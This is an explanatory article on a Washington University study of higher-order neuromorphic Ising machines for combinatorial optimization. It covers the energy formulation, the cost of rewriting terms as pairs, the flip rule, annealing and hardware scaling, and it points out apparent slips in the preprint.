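# The Washington University Study of "Discovery Machines" for Hard Optimization Problems

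## What did the Washington University team publish, and what kind of machine is it?

Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) uses the term "discovery machine" for a computer that searches for the best solution among an enormous number of candidates. The term comes from *How to build a discovery machine*, WashU's May 2026 announcement of a paper in *Nature Communications*. The announcement contrasts discovery machines with two more familiar kinds of AI machine, for inference and for learning. Engineers call this sort of computer an Ising machine, and the paper's main title is *Higher-order neuromorphic Ising machines*. According to the subtitle, two components, "autoencoders and Fowler-Nordheim annealers", are all you need to make such machines scale.

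Shantanu Chakrabartty, a professor of engineering at WashU, led the work, and his doctoral student Faiek Ahsan is the first author. Nine more authors come from WashU, the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, Heidelberg University, Johns Hopkins University and the University of California, Santa Cruz. The team had described the same machine in a preprint in June 2025, eleven months before the announcement. *Higher-Order Neuromorphic Ising Machines* (Ahsan, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) contains the design, the tests and a long supplement. The figures below for the method and the tests come from that preprint, and the journal version may differ.

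The machine works directly with conditions that involve three or more variables, whereas most Ising machines can handle variables only in pairs. On a standard family of logic problems, it found better solutions in fewer steps than NeuroSA, the group's 2025 pairs-only machine, when both used the same cooling schedule. Ahsan and colleagues also argue that the search would converge on a best possible solution if given unlimited time.

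The collaboration grew out of workshops. *A Eureka machine that thinks like nature and explores what AI cannot*, the announcement from the Indian partner, IISc, describes a community of engineers who meet regularly in Bangalore, in Telluride, Colorado, and at the CapoCaccia workshop in Europe. A 2025 working group in Bangalore motivated the study, and a 2024 group in Telluride motivated the hardware design. Ahsan and Chakrabartty then worked out the architecture and planned the benchmarks, while Saptarshi Maiti of IISc built and tested the version that runs on a chip.

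The US National Science Foundation supported the work. The preprint lists two of its grants and WashU lists three. Other support came from a McDonnell International Scholars Academy seed grant, the European Union's Horizon Europe programme (for the two Heidelberg authors), the Pratiksha Trust in India and a Fulbright-Nehru fellowship. The one declared competing interest is that Chakrabartty is named as an inventor on US and international patents for systems based on Fowler-Nordheim dynamics, the second of the two components in the subtitle. Washington University manages the rights. In the preprint, the group offers its code and data on reasonable request.

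### Combinations, spins and energy

Combinatorial optimization means finding the best choice among a finite but huge number of combinations. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through five towns. There are only 12 possible routes if direction doesn't matter, so anyone can measure them all. With ten towns there are 181,440. With twenty there are about 61 quadrillion, and a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need nearly two years. Good algorithms avoid most of that work, but no known method stays fast on every large case. *Ising machines*, a review of the field by Mohseni, McMahon and Byrnes (2022), lists planning, logistics, manufacturing and drug design among the areas where such problems occur.

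Physicists have a compact way to write these problems. A *spin* is a variable that is either +1 or −1. The name comes from the Ising model of magnetism, in which each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down. The *energy* is a score for a setting of all the spins, and lower is better. A setting with the lowest possible energy is a *ground state*, and a problem may have several. If the energy is defined so that better solutions score lower, a ground state is a best solution to the original problem.

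The energy is a sum of *interaction terms*. Each one is a weight multiplied by the product of some of the spins, and the number of spins in the product is the term's *order*. In symbols,

$$E = -\sum_k J_k\, T_k,$$

where $T_k$ is the product of the spins in term $k$, always +1 or −1, and $J_k$ is that term's weight. A second-order term involves a pair of spins. A higher-order term involves three or more.

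In an example with three spins, A, B and C, each pair has the weight −1, so the energy is AB + BC + CA. Each product is −1 when its two spins differ, which lowers the energy. But each spin has only two possible values, so the three cannot all differ from one another. When all three match, the energy is 3. When one differs from the other two, two products are −1 and the third is +1, so the energy is −1. Six of the eight possible settings have this energy, and all six are ground states.

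### The test problems

That triangle is a small case of MAX-CUT, the first of the study's two main test problems. The task is to split a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible cross from one group to the other. Each node gets a spin, and the spin's sign gives the node's group. In the triangle's best split, two of the three links cross. One of the networks that Ahsan and colleagues used has 800 nodes and 4,661 links, and the number of ways to split it has 241 digits. In the best known split, 3,050 links cross, but Ahsan and colleagues treat the true optimum as unknown. Mohseni and colleagues point to direct uses of MAX-CUT in circuit design, machine learning and computer vision.

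MAX-SAT, the other main test, comes from logic. Its variables are true or false, and its conditions are *clauses* such as "A or B or not C", which fails only when A and B are false and C is true. The task is to choose values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. A single clause is easy to satisfy, but hundreds are hard because they share variables, and changing a variable to satisfy one clause can break others. In MAX-3SAT, each clause has three variables. The study's largest MAX-3SAT problems have 250 variables and 1,065 clauses.

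The study also includes XOR-SAT, a related problem in which each condition specifies whether an odd or an even number of certain variables must be true.

The table sorts the eight settings of three spins by energy for the triangle, for one XOR-SAT condition ("an odd number of A, B and C are true"), and for the MAX-SAT clause above. The signs give A, B and C in that order. A plus sign is a spin of +1, which means "true" in the two logic problems.

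| Problem | Ground states (energy −1) | All other settings |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-CUT triangle | The six settings in which the spins do not all match | +++ and −−−, with energy 3 |
| XOR-SAT condition | +++, +−−, −+− and −−+ | ++−, +−+, −++ and −−−, with energy 1 |
| MAX-SAT clause | The seven settings that satisfy the clause | −−+, with energy 7 |

The three problems require different kinds of interaction terms. The triangle, like every MAX-CUT problem, requires only pairwise terms. The XOR-SAT energy is a single third-order term, −ABC. Each combination of values for A and B appears exactly once among its four ground states, and the same is true for the other two pairs. An energy with only single-spin and pairwise terms in these three spins therefore cannot have exactly those four ground states.

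The clause is a mixture. Following the recipe in the preprint's supplement, its energy is

$$-A - B + C + AB - BC - CA + ABC,$$

which comes to −1 whenever the clause holds and to 7 in the one case where it fails. The last term has order three, and a clause with five or seven variables produces terms of order five or seven in the same way. This is why Ahsan and colleagues treat MAX-SAT as the natural test for a higher-order machine, and MAX-CUT as a check that the machine also copes with problems made of pairs. (They use the word "clause" for interaction terms too, which can confuse a reader, because the one logical clause above expands into seven interaction terms.)

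### Ising machines

An Ising machine is hardware or software that solves a problem by searching for the ground state of a system of spins. Mohseni and colleagues note that any problem in the class NP, roughly the problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, has an Ising version that is only moderately larger. A machine that was very good at finding ground states would therefore be useful for many other problems. The field uses "solve" loosely. Many applications need only a good solution, and the review mainly covers machines that are designed to find good solutions and cannot certify that they have found the best one.

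*A detailed algorithmic study on a reuse-aware, near memory, all-digital Ising machine* (2026) separates machines that are physical Ising systems from machines that update spins step by step. In the physical kind, each spin is a real object, such as a superconducting circuit in a D-Wave quantum annealer, a pulse of light or an electronic oscillator. The objects influence one another, and the operator reads the state they settle into. In the step-by-step kind, a digital circuit stores the spins as bits and works out which to flip next.

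The Washington University machine, as tested, is one of the step-by-step machines. Ahsan and colleagues ran it as a program on an ordinary processor and as a circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Neither version used quantum hardware.

### What "neuromorphic" means here

Neuromorphic computing is modeled on the organization of nervous systems. An ordinary processor carries out a list of instructions timed by a clock, while a neuromorphic system consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and sends a brief signal, called a spike, only when the total crosses a threshold. Ahsan and colleagues see three advantages in this for Ising problems: the neurons respond to events without waiting for a clock, many of them can work at once, and noise, which engineers usually try to suppress, helps the search.

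In the team's design, one set of neurons represents the spins and another represents the interaction terms. When a spin's neuron spikes, that spin flips, and every interaction term that contains it changes sign. The problem determines the connections between the two sets. The network does not learn from data as the neural networks behind chatbots do, although the paper uses a term from them, "autoencoder".

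The label fits the design better than it fits the tested hardware. Ahsan and colleagues write that a fully asynchronous machine, one with no clock, would be ideal, but that most existing accelerators have clocks. They adapted the method to their FPGA, which ran at 100 million clock cycles per second.

### Simulated annealing

The search is a form of simulated annealing, a method that Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi introduced in 1983. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets the atoms in a hot metal settle into an orderly arrangement. The computer version starts with the spins set at random and tries flipping them. It accepts flips that lower the energy and sometimes accepts flips that raise it.

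A search may have to accept a worse position to reach the best one. For example, the eight corners of a cube can be treated as nodes and its twelve edges as links, with the task of finding the largest cut. In one colouring, the corners of the top face alternate between black and white, and each bottom corner has the same colour as the one above it. The eight edges around the two faces join black to white, but the four upright edges do not, so the cut is 8. Changing the colour of any single corner gains one crossing link and loses two, which leaves 7. A search that took only improvements would therefore stop at 8 and never find the largest cut.

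Yet accepting one bad move makes it possible to reach a perfect split, with all twelve links crossing. Changing one top corner lowers the cut to 7. Changing a neighbouring top corner then raises it to 8, and changing the remaining two raises it to 9 and then 12. Large problems have enormous numbers of these dead ends, and escaping from one may take many bad moves in a row. Physicists call them local minima because they picture the energy as a landscape of hills and valleys.

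Simulated annealing uses a number called the temperature to control how often the search accepts moves that worsen the solution. While the temperature is high, the search accepts these moves often and explores widely. As the temperature falls, it rarely accepts them, especially large ones, and it settles into a low valley. Fast cooling tends to trap the search in a poor valley, while slow cooling takes longer but gives it more chances to climb out. In the Washington University machine, the Fowler-Nordheim annealer sets the pace of the cooling.

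## Why is it costly to rewrite a problem as pairs of variables?

The standard input for Ising hardware is an energy function whose terms each involve one spin or a pair of spins, as *Evaluating the Performance of Direct Higher-Order Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) notes. But many practical conditions involve three or more variables at once. For example, an XOR gate in a digital circuit has two inputs and one output, which is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Error-correcting codes rely on parity checks, which are XOR-SAT conditions on groups of bits.

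Users of pairwise machines handle higher-order terms with quadratization, which rewrites them as pairs by adding extra spins. The best solutions stay the same, but the rewritten problem has more spins, more connections, and usually a wider range of weights.

### One term, one extra spin

The smallest example is the XOR-SAT energy from the previous section, $-s_1 s_2 s_3$, which is lowest when the product of the three spins is +1. Three spins are not enough for a pairwise version, so the conversion adds a fourth, $a$, and uses the energy

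$$(s_1+s_2+s_3+2a-1)^2.$$

A square cannot fall below zero. If the product of the three original spins is +1, one of the two values of $a$ brings the square down to zero. If the product is −1, the best it can reach is 4. Only the sum of the three spins matters, so four rows cover every case:

| Spins equal to −1 | Sum | Product | Energy if a = +1 | Energy if a = −1 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
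| 0 | 3 | +1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 4 | 36 | 4 |

Multiplying out the square shows that it contains nothing beyond pairs. Any spin times itself is 1, so the squared parts add up to a constant, and the energy becomes

$$8 + 2(s_1s_2+s_2s_3+s_3s_1) + 4a(s_1+s_2+s_3) - 2(s_1+s_2+s_3) - 4a.$$

There are six pair couplings. The three between original spins have strength 2, and the three that involve $a$ have strength 4. There are also four single-spin terms.

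Checking the arithmetic at two settings gives values that match the table. With all three spins at +1 and $a$ at −1, the expression is 8 + 6 − 12 − 6 + 4 = 0. With $s_3$ changed to −1 and $a$ to +1, it is 8 − 2 + 4 − 2 − 4 = 4.

Ahsan and colleagues use the same conversion, taken from *A Direct Mapping of Max k-SAT and High Order Parity Checks* (Chancellor, Zohren and colleagues, 2016). Their formula is half of this square, apart from a constant and the sign of $a$. Halving the square makes the gap between a satisfied and a violated condition 2, the same as in the original term. On that scale, one term of weight 1 becomes six couplings of strength 1 or 2.

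(If a condition requires a product of −1, the three original spins change sign inside the square. The preprint's supplement instead prints a minus sign in front of the whole converted expression, which would leave only one of the four solutions as a ground state. This may be just a slip in the notation.)

### What the extra spin does to the search

Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are +1 and $s_3$ is −1, so the condition fails. In the original energy, flipping any one of the three spins fixes it. In the pairwise version, if $a$ is +1, flipping $s_1$ or $s_2$ lowers the energy from 4 to 0, but flipping $s_3$ raises it to 16. If $a$ is −1, $s_3$ is the only one of the three spins whose flip helps. A search that mostly accepts improvements will often reject a move that would have solved the original problem.

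Moving between solutions also takes more flips. Going from three spins at +1 to a solution with two of them at −1 takes two flips in the original problem but three in the converted one, because $a$ has to change as well. Ahsan and colleagues write that conversion may make the energy landscape more rugged, and this is a small example. Their tests, in which the higher-order machine beat NeuroSA on converted problems, fit that explanation.

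Some evidence comes from a very different kind of machine, a simulated optimizer that computes with radio signals, described in *RAOA* (2026). Rewriting a 3-SAT problem as pairs of variables increased the number of variables from 8 to 17, and the success rate with eight passes fell from 98.9% to 16.1%. *RAOA* notes that other penalty weights or more passes could change the comparison, and that the result does not show the direct approach is always better.

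### The cost at scale

Only one of the seven interaction terms in a three-variable MAX-SAT clause is third-order, so one extra spin per clause is enough to rewrite it as pairs. The study's largest MAX-3SAT problems, with 250 variables and 1,065 clauses, have 1,315 spins after conversion. The number of possible settings grows from 76 digits long to 396. Those figures overstate the added difficulty, since most of the new settings combine an old setting with badly chosen extra spins, but the search still has to move through them.

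Hard problems grow the most when rewritten. *Augmented Electronic Ising Machine as an Effective SAT Solver* (2023) reports that the most difficult 3-SAT problems have around 4.17 clauses per variable, so the extra spins outnumber the original ones by about four to one. Clauses of two variables need no extra spins. *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018) gives the example of a problem with 200 variables and 30,000 two-variable clauses, which fits on 200 spins.

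For longer clauses, Ahsan and colleagues compared problem sizes before and after conversion, using ten problems at each of five orders. They assumed Chancellor and colleagues' general method, which adds as many spins to a clause as the clause has variables, except that a three-variable clause needs only one. The preprint plots the resulting ratios. The totals below follow from the problem sizes it lists:

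| Variables per clause | Variables | Clauses | Spins after conversion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 1,065 | 1,315 | 5 times |
| 5 | 250 | 5,279 | 26,645 | 107 times |
| 7 | 120 | 10,535 | 73,865 | 616 times |
| 9 | 75 | 26,553 | 239,052 | 3,187 times |
| 11 | 50 | 70,936 | 780,346 | 15,607 times |

This growth is exponential in the order, as Ahsan and colleagues say, but most of it comes from the choice of problems. The number of extra spins per clause rises only from 1 to 11, while the number of clauses per variable rises from about 4 to about 1,400. That second rise occurs because random problems with long clauses become hard only when they have a huge number of clauses. A practical problem with a handful of eleven-variable conditions would need a few dozen extra spins.

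Bybee, Kleyko and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Efficient optimization with higher-order ising machines*, but they split long clauses into three-variable clauses before converting them. They too found that the pairwise versions were much larger, with up to three orders of magnitude more variables and one order of magnitude more connections.

The preprint's figures for connections are harder to interpret because they include zeros. Its "interconnection ratio" divides the size of the pairwise machine's coupling matrix by the size of the higher-order machine's matrix, which has a row for each interaction term and a column for each spin. For the 250-variable problem, the pairwise matrix has about 1.73 million entries and the higher-order one at most 1.13 million. Nearly all of these are zeros, which Ahsan and colleagues' own design leaves out. The pairwise matrix has at most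 12,780 nonzero entries and the higher-order one at most 9,835, so the saving in connections at order three is modest.

The direct form also gets big at high orders. A clause with eleven variables expands into 2,047 interaction terms, so the largest problem in the table has up to 145 million of them before terms shared between clauses merge. Bybee and colleagues point out that it is better to keep each long clause as a single product than to expand it.

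### A wider range of weights

Extra spins are useful only if the couplings force them to take the right values. In Chancellor and colleagues' general method, the extra spins record how many parts of the clause are true. For a four-variable clause, they read 0000 when all four parts are true, 0001 when three are, and so on up to 1111 when none are, which is the only pattern that carries the clause's penalty. The couplings have to be much stronger than this penalty for the count to be reliable, so the hardware must hold large weights accurately enough to preserve a small difference between them.

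Weights also add up when conditions share variables. The preprint's demonstration problem has 10 variables and 10 three-variable parity conditions, with each variable appearing in three conditions. In the direct form, every weight is +1 or −1. The converted form has 20 spins, the couplings to the extra spins have strength 2, and the single-spin terms can reach 3.

In the supplement's pairwise version of a MAX-3SAT clause, all the weights have size 1, as they do in the direct version, but violating the clause raises the energy by 4 instead of 8. Matching the direct version's penalty would mean doubling every weight.

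Bybee and colleagues found that converting problems to pairs of variables raised the precision needed for coupling weights from one bit to as many as six. This matters for machines that store weights with low precision. *QUBOLite* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for pairwise problems, notes that quantum annealers are such machines, so the range of weights significantly affects how well they solve a problem.

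The D-Wave annealers that Chancellor and colleagues had in mind add a further difficulty, because each spin on the chip connects to only a few others. To give one spin more connections, the user links several physical spins so strongly that they always agree. These links must be much stronger than every other coupling on the chip.

### What a different conversion would change

For three-variable clauses, a different conversion method would change the weights more than the number of spins. The survey *Quadratization in discrete optimization and quantum mechanics* (2019) gives a lower bound of $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - 1$ extra variables for a product of $k$ variables, which is one when $k = 3$. The study's largest MAX-3SAT problems therefore need at least 1,315 spins if the conversion is exact and treats each clause separately, so the comparison with NeuroSA did not use more spins than such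 a conversion requires.

Rosenberg's substitution, perhaps the most widely used method, adds one variable per clause as well. It works with variables that are 0 or 1, replaces the product $x_1x_2$ with a new variable $z$, and adds the penalty

$$P\,(x_1x_2 - 2x_1z - 2x_2z + 3z), \qquad P > 1.$$

The penalty is zero when $z$ equals $x_1x_2$ and at least $P$ when it does not.

Bybee and colleagues used D-Wave's software, which lets the user request a larger energy gap between satisfied and violated clauses. As they raised the requested gap, the number of extra variables per clause rose from one to two, three and then five. With five per clause, the 250-variable problem would need 5,575 spins.

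The preprint's assumption can be improved more for longer clauses. *Quadratization of Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2014) proves that $(k-1)/2$ extra variables, rounded down, are enough for a product of $k$ variables. A clause's violation can be written as such a product, which equals 1 only when every part of the clause is false. An eleven-variable clause then needs 5 extra variables instead of 11, and the last problem in the table needs 354,730 spins instead of 780,346. Even at the survey's lower bound of 3 extra variables per clause, it would need 212,858, more than 4,000 times the original 50. A better method would shrink the totals by a factor of two to four, but they would still rise steeply, mainly because of the number of clauses.

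According to *On Quadratization of Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2014), the compact method introduces a positive term for every pair of variables in the product, which means 55 terms for eleven variables. These terms take the energy far from the special class of pairwise problems, called submodular, that computers can solve quickly.

*Solving (Max) 3-SAT via Quadratic Unconstrained Binary Optimization* (2023) describes a conversion that can further reduce the number of extra variables because several clauses can sometimes share one. *Pattern QUBOs* (2023) describes inexact conversions, in which only six of a clause's seven satisfying settings have the lowest energy. Clauses converted this way need no extra variables, but the ground state may no longer be a best solution to the original problem.

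### The case for staying with pairs

Pairwise hardware is simple. Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a coupling between two spins can be a resistor, a capacitor or a direct digital link, and that third-order terms are harder to build. The software for converting problems to pairwise form is also mature. *A reduction scheme for general-order Ising-like Hamiltonians in quantum heuristic solvers* (2026) calls conversion one of the common ways to solve higher-order problems, and packages such as PyQUBO and D-Wave's Ocean do it automatically. Someone whose problem is already pairwise, such as MAX-CUT, or has only a few conditions involving more than two variables, has little reason to give up pairwise hardware and software.

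Fewer variables do not always make a problem easier to run. *Quantum optimization beyond QUBO for industrial logistics and scheduling* (2026) compared the pairwise and higher-order forms for gate-based quantum computers, which work quite differently from the Washington University machine. The higher-order form needed fewer qubits but much longer circuits, so the pairwise form remained easier to run on current devices.

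According to Bybee and colleagues, engineers also long avoided higher-order machines because the number of possible interactions grows very fast with the order. Among 250 variables there are 31,125 possible pairs and 2,573,000 possible triples, and wiring up every triple would be impractical. But a problem with 1,065 three-variable clauses uses at most 1,065 of those triples, so a machine that builds only the problem's terms can avoid most of that wiring.

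## How does the machine search without breaking the problem into pairs?

The Washington University machine gives each interaction term its own neuron, which stores the product of all the term's spins, whether there are two or eleven, so the machine never has to split a term into pairs. Flipping a spin can only reverse a product's sign, so the machine can update its products without multiplying the spins again.

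### The flip rule

The energy is the same weighted sum of products as before, now written with a matrix $H$ that records which spins belong to which terms:

$$E = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} J_k T_k, \qquad T_k = \prod_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{H_{ki}},$$

for a problem with $N$ spins and $M$ interaction terms. The matrix has a row for each term and a column for each spin, and $H_{ki}$ is 1 if spin $i$ is in term $k$ and 0 if it is not. Any spin raised to the power 0 equals 1, so spins outside a term drop out of its product.

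Suppose spin $i$ flips. A term that contains it goes from $T_k$ to $-T_k$, and its contribution to the energy goes from $-J_kT_k$ to $+J_kT_k$, a change of $2J_kT_k$. Terms without the spin contribute no change. The total is

$$\Delta E_i = 2\sum_{k=1}^{M} H_{ki}\, J_k\, T_k.$$

To calculate the effect of flipping a spin, the machine adds up one stored number for each term that contains the spin. The calculation is the same however many spins each term contains. The study's largest MAX-3SAT problems have 250 variables and at most 4,510 terms, and a spin belongs to at most 39 of those terms on average.

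The formula handles interactions of any order, but some practical problems do not fit it directly. Variables with more than two states need several spins each. *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines from Optimization to Generative AI* (2026) notes that no closed-form energy function exists for influences that run in only one direction. The flip rule therefore does not apply to them.

Because the stored products are exactly +1 or −1, a long product counts as much as a short one with the same weight. This is harder to achieve in an analog machine, where spins can have intermediate values. If three spins are each 0.5, the product of two is 0.25 and the product of all three is 0.125. *How to Incorporate Higher-order Interactions in Analog Ising Machines* (2025) treats such imbalances as a particular difficulty for 3-SAT, which mixes single spins, pairs and triples. Its best results came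 from using only the sign of each spin in the interactions.

### A worked example

This example has three spins and three terms, and starts at $s_1 = +1$, $s_2 = +1$, $s_3 = -1$. The middle columns of the table are the matrix $H$.

| Term | Weight | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Product at the start | Product after $s_2$ flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1s_2s_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| $s_1s_2$ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
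| $s_2s_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

At the start, weight times product is −1 in every row, so the energy is 3. The flip rule gives the effect of each possible move:

| Spin to flip | Sum of weight × product over its terms | Change in energy | New energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| $s_2$ | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| $s_3$ | −2 | −4 | −1 |

Flipping $s_2$ reaches a ground state at once, since three terms with weights of size 1 cannot add up to less than −3.

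Flipping $s_1$ also lowers the energy, to −1, but it leads to a dead end. From there the three possible flips change the energy by +4, +2 and 0. The flip that leaves the energy unchanged leads to a second setting with energy −1, and another such flip leads to a third, but no single flip from any of the three lowers the energy. One way out is to flip $s_2$, which raises the energy to 1, and then flip $s_1$ back, which lowers it to −3.

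### One cycle of the search

The machine begins with random spins and calculates all the products once. In each cycle after that, every spin's neuron multiplies the weight by the product for each of its terms and adds up the results. This sum, $S_i$, is half the change in energy that flipping the spin would cause.

The neuron then compares $S_i$ with a noisy threshold. In the derivation that Ahsan and colleagues give, and leaving out two small constants, it can fire if

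$$S_i < \tau \ln(1/u),$$

where $u$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the Fowler-Nordheim annealer lowers during the run. The right-hand side is positive, so any flip that lowers the energy passes. A flip that raises it passes with probability $e^{-S_i/\tau}$, which is the usual rule of simulated annealing. The escape from the dead end above needs a flip with $S_i = 1$. That passes 37% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 2% of the time at 0.25.

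When a neuron fires, its spike goes to every term that contains the spin, and those terms reverse their signs. The new signs are the input for the next cycle.

A neuron that switches between two states in this way is called a "toggle neuron". On standard neuromorphic hardware, two ordinary neurons can do the same job, with one spiking when the product rises to +1 and the other when it falls to −1. The design also gives each term's neuron its own small threshold so that stray signals in an analog circuit do not trigger a change.

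The machine's working memory is the list of products, which the published pseudocode returns as its output. A user who wants the solution also needs the spins, and can find them, for instance, by counting how often each one has flipped since the start.

The preprint is inconsistent about the threshold. Its main text and pseudocode reverse the sign of the noise, so that a neuron fires when $S_i$ is below $\tau \ln u$, again leaving out the constants. This threshold is always negative, so a machine built this way would accept only improvements and stay stuck in the dead end. Ahsan and colleagues also write that the thresholds are "large and negative" early in a run and that the search mainly follows the energy downhill, which fits the reversed version better than the derivation. The reversal is probably a slip, since the machine's results on large problems would be hard to explain without any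 worsening moves, but only the code would show which rule the team ran.

### In what sense it is an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. Training adjusts the connections until the rebuilt version resembles the original. By then, the middle layer holds a compressed code for the input.

Ahsan and colleagues use the structure of such a network. The outer layers hold the $M$ products and the middle layer holds the $N$ spins. The encoder uses $H$ and the weights to turn the products into one sum per spin, and the decoder uses $H$ again to turn spikes into sign changes. The network isn't trained, and it isn't designed to reproduce its input. Its output differs from its input by whatever the last spike changed, and becomes the next input.

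The machine searches by flipping spins rather than changing their products directly, because the products are not independent. In the MAX-CUT triangle from the first section, the products AB, BC and CA always multiply to +1, so only four of their eight sign combinations can occur. Reversing AB alone would give a combination that no setting of A, B and C can produce. Flipping A changes both AB and CA, so the result is always consistent.

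The middle layer is typically narrow, but it does not have to be. The preprint describes the number of spins as smaller than the number of terms, but its demonstration problem has ten of each, and the flip rule works just as well there.

Ahsan and colleagues also proposed, but did not build, a biological version of the network based on dendrites, the branches through which a nerve cell receives signals. Each branch would replace a spin's neuron, and the cell body would combine the signals from several branches into one product. The proposal does not account for the order in which signals arrive within a short time window, although order can matter in real dendrites.

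### One flip at a time

The flip rule assumes that the other spins stay fixed. In the worked example, flipping $s_1$ or $s_3$ alone lowers the energy by 4. Flipping both also lowers it by 4, not 8, because the term that contains both spins changes sign twice and so keeps its original value. Flipping $s_1$ and $s_2$ together lowers the energy by 2, although their separate changes add up to 10.

Simultaneous flips can also trap a search in a loop. Suppose two spins would have a lower energy if they matched, but one is +1 and the other −1. Flipping either one alone would lower the energy. If both flip, they still differ, and the same thing can happen on the next step. Aadit, Grimaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Massively Parallel Probabilistic Computing with Sparse Ising Machines*, describe such oscillations as the reason connected spins normally have to take turns.

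In the fully asynchronous design, a second source of noise makes it likely, but not certain, that only one neuron fires at a time. At each moment it raises most thresholds so high that those neurons cannot fire. If each of 250 neurons were able to fire on one step in 250, chosen independently, two or more would be able to fire together on 26% of steps. Making each neuron able to fire a tenth as often would cut that to 0.5%, but on 90% of steps no neuron would be able to fire.

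The versions that Ahsan and colleagues tested ran on clocked hardware and did not need this second noise source. In one version, all the neurons compare their sums with their thresholds at once. An arbiter then randomly picks one of the neurons that passed and discards the rest. The advantage over trying one neuron per step is large at low temperatures, when most flips fail. If each of 250 neurons had a 2% chance of passing, trying one per step would flip a neuron on 2% of steps, while this method would flip one on more than 99%. Ahsan and colleagues call the method "rejection-free sampling", although a step in which no neuron passes still changes nothing.

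The arbiter does not favor the best flip, so when all three neurons pass at the start of the worked example, the machine has a one-in-three chance of going straight to the ground state and a two-in-three chance of landing in the dead end.

### Graph coloring

Spins that share no term can safely flip together, because neither flip affects the other's sum. Graph coloring finds groups of such spins. It links any two spins that appear in the same term, then assigns colors so that linked spins never share one. The machine goes through the colors one at a time. Within a color, every neuron that passes its threshold fires, with no need for an arbiter.

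Finding the smallest number of colors is a hard problem, so Ahsan and colleagues follow Aadit and colleagues in using DSATUR, a quick method that gives good colorings but not always the best. It repeatedly colors the spin whose neighbors already have the largest number of different colors. DSATUR needed seven colors for the 800-node MAX-CUT problem, so the machine can give every spin a chance to flip in seven steps, with an average of 114 spins per step. The team found that this sped up the early part of the search most.

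The method depends on sparse problems, in which most pairs of spins share no term. Aadit and colleagues found that a few colors were enough when fewer than about 1% of the possible links were present. If every spin is linked to every other, each needs its own color, and the machine must go back to updating one spin at a time. Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the arbiter version for such cases.

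High-order terms make the limit easier to reach. A term with eleven spins links all eleven to one another, so the problem needs at least eleven colors. In the random MAX-SAT problems that the preprint uses to compare sizes, about one pair of variables in ten shares a clause when each clause has three variables. With five variables per clause, about four pairs in five do, and with seven or more, practically every pair does. Coloring allows almost no parallel work on those problems, although a practical problem with a few long conditions could still be sparse.

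Aadit and colleagues made dense problems sparser for their own pairwise machine. They split a heavily connected spin into two copies, divide its links between them, and add a strong coupling that makes the copies agree. In their circuit-based form, one 3-SAT problem with 100 variables took 531 spins, including one with 498 neighbors. After splitting, it had 1,935 spins with at most four neighbors each, and the number of colors it needed fell from seven to four. As with quadratization, the drawback is that the search has to keep extra spins consistent. Ahsan and colleagues leave open whether splitting would be worthwhile for a higher-order machine.

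### Does the hardware cost depend on the order?

Ahsan and colleagues write that earlier higher-order machines need hardware that grows as $n^p$ for $n$ spins and terms of order $p$, while the hardware for their machine grows as $n^2$ whatever the order. The $n^2$ claim is true only if the number of terms stays roughly in proportion to the number of spins.

The resources needed for a single term grow slowly with its order. The term's neuron stores one bit at any order, but it needs a connection to and from each of its spins, so a term with $p$ spins has $2p$ connections. Bybee and colleagues counted the same number for designs with a central node for each interaction. Connecting the spins directly to one another takes $p(p-1)$ connections, which is 110 at order eleven instead of 22.

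The number of terms is the larger issue. The matrix $H$ has $M \times N$ entries, which grows as $n^2$ only if $M$ grows in step with $N$, and nothing in the design ensures that. If a problem used every possible triple of 250 spins, the machine would need more than 2.5 million neurons for the products. The $n^p$ figure for earlier machines is for this dense case, while the $n^2$ figure is for a sparse one, so the two are not directly comparable. Storing the products avoids multiplying spins again at every step, but the machine still needs one product per term.

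MAX-SAT is a demanding test of the claim, because a clause with $k$ variables expands into $2^k - 1$ products, and each distinct product becomes a row of $H$. Clauses can share products, and there are only so many short products to go round. Allowing for both, the preprint's problem sizes give these upper limits:

| Variables per clause | Variables | Clauses | Most products the machine could need | Products per variable |
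|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 1,065 | 4,510 | 18 |
| 5 | 250 | 5,279 | 115,839 | 463 |
| 7 | 120 | 10,535 | 962,340 | 8,020 |
| 9 | 75 | 26,553 | 8.1 million | 108,000 |
| 11 | 50 | 70,936 | 58 million | 1.2 million |

Much of the growth comes from the rising number of clauses, as it did for the pairwise versions in the previous section, but the expansion also adds a great deal, with up to about 800 products per clause at order eleven. The circuits that add up each spin's inputs grow too. Ahsan and colleagues arrange the adders as a tree, whose depth rises only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. An average spin needs about 6 layers at order three and 23 at order eleven, but the bottom layer at order eleven would have millions of adders.

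By this count, the higher-order machine can be larger than the pairwise one. Even at order three, it can need 4,510 neurons for products and 250 for spins, while the pairwise version has 1,315 spins. But the 250 spins determine the products, so the product neurons add no new settings to search, unlike the extra spins in the pairwise version.

Parity problems suit the design much better, and for them the claim is nearly true as written. An XOR-SAT condition is a single product however many variables it has, so a condition with eleven variables needs one neuron and 22 connections.

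An earlier design avoids expanding logical clauses. *Computing High-Degree Polynomial Gradients in Memory* (Bhattacharya, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit whose area grows with the number of variables times the number of terms, regardless of the order. The paper appeared more than a year before the Washington University preprint, so not every earlier higher-order design grew as $n^p$.

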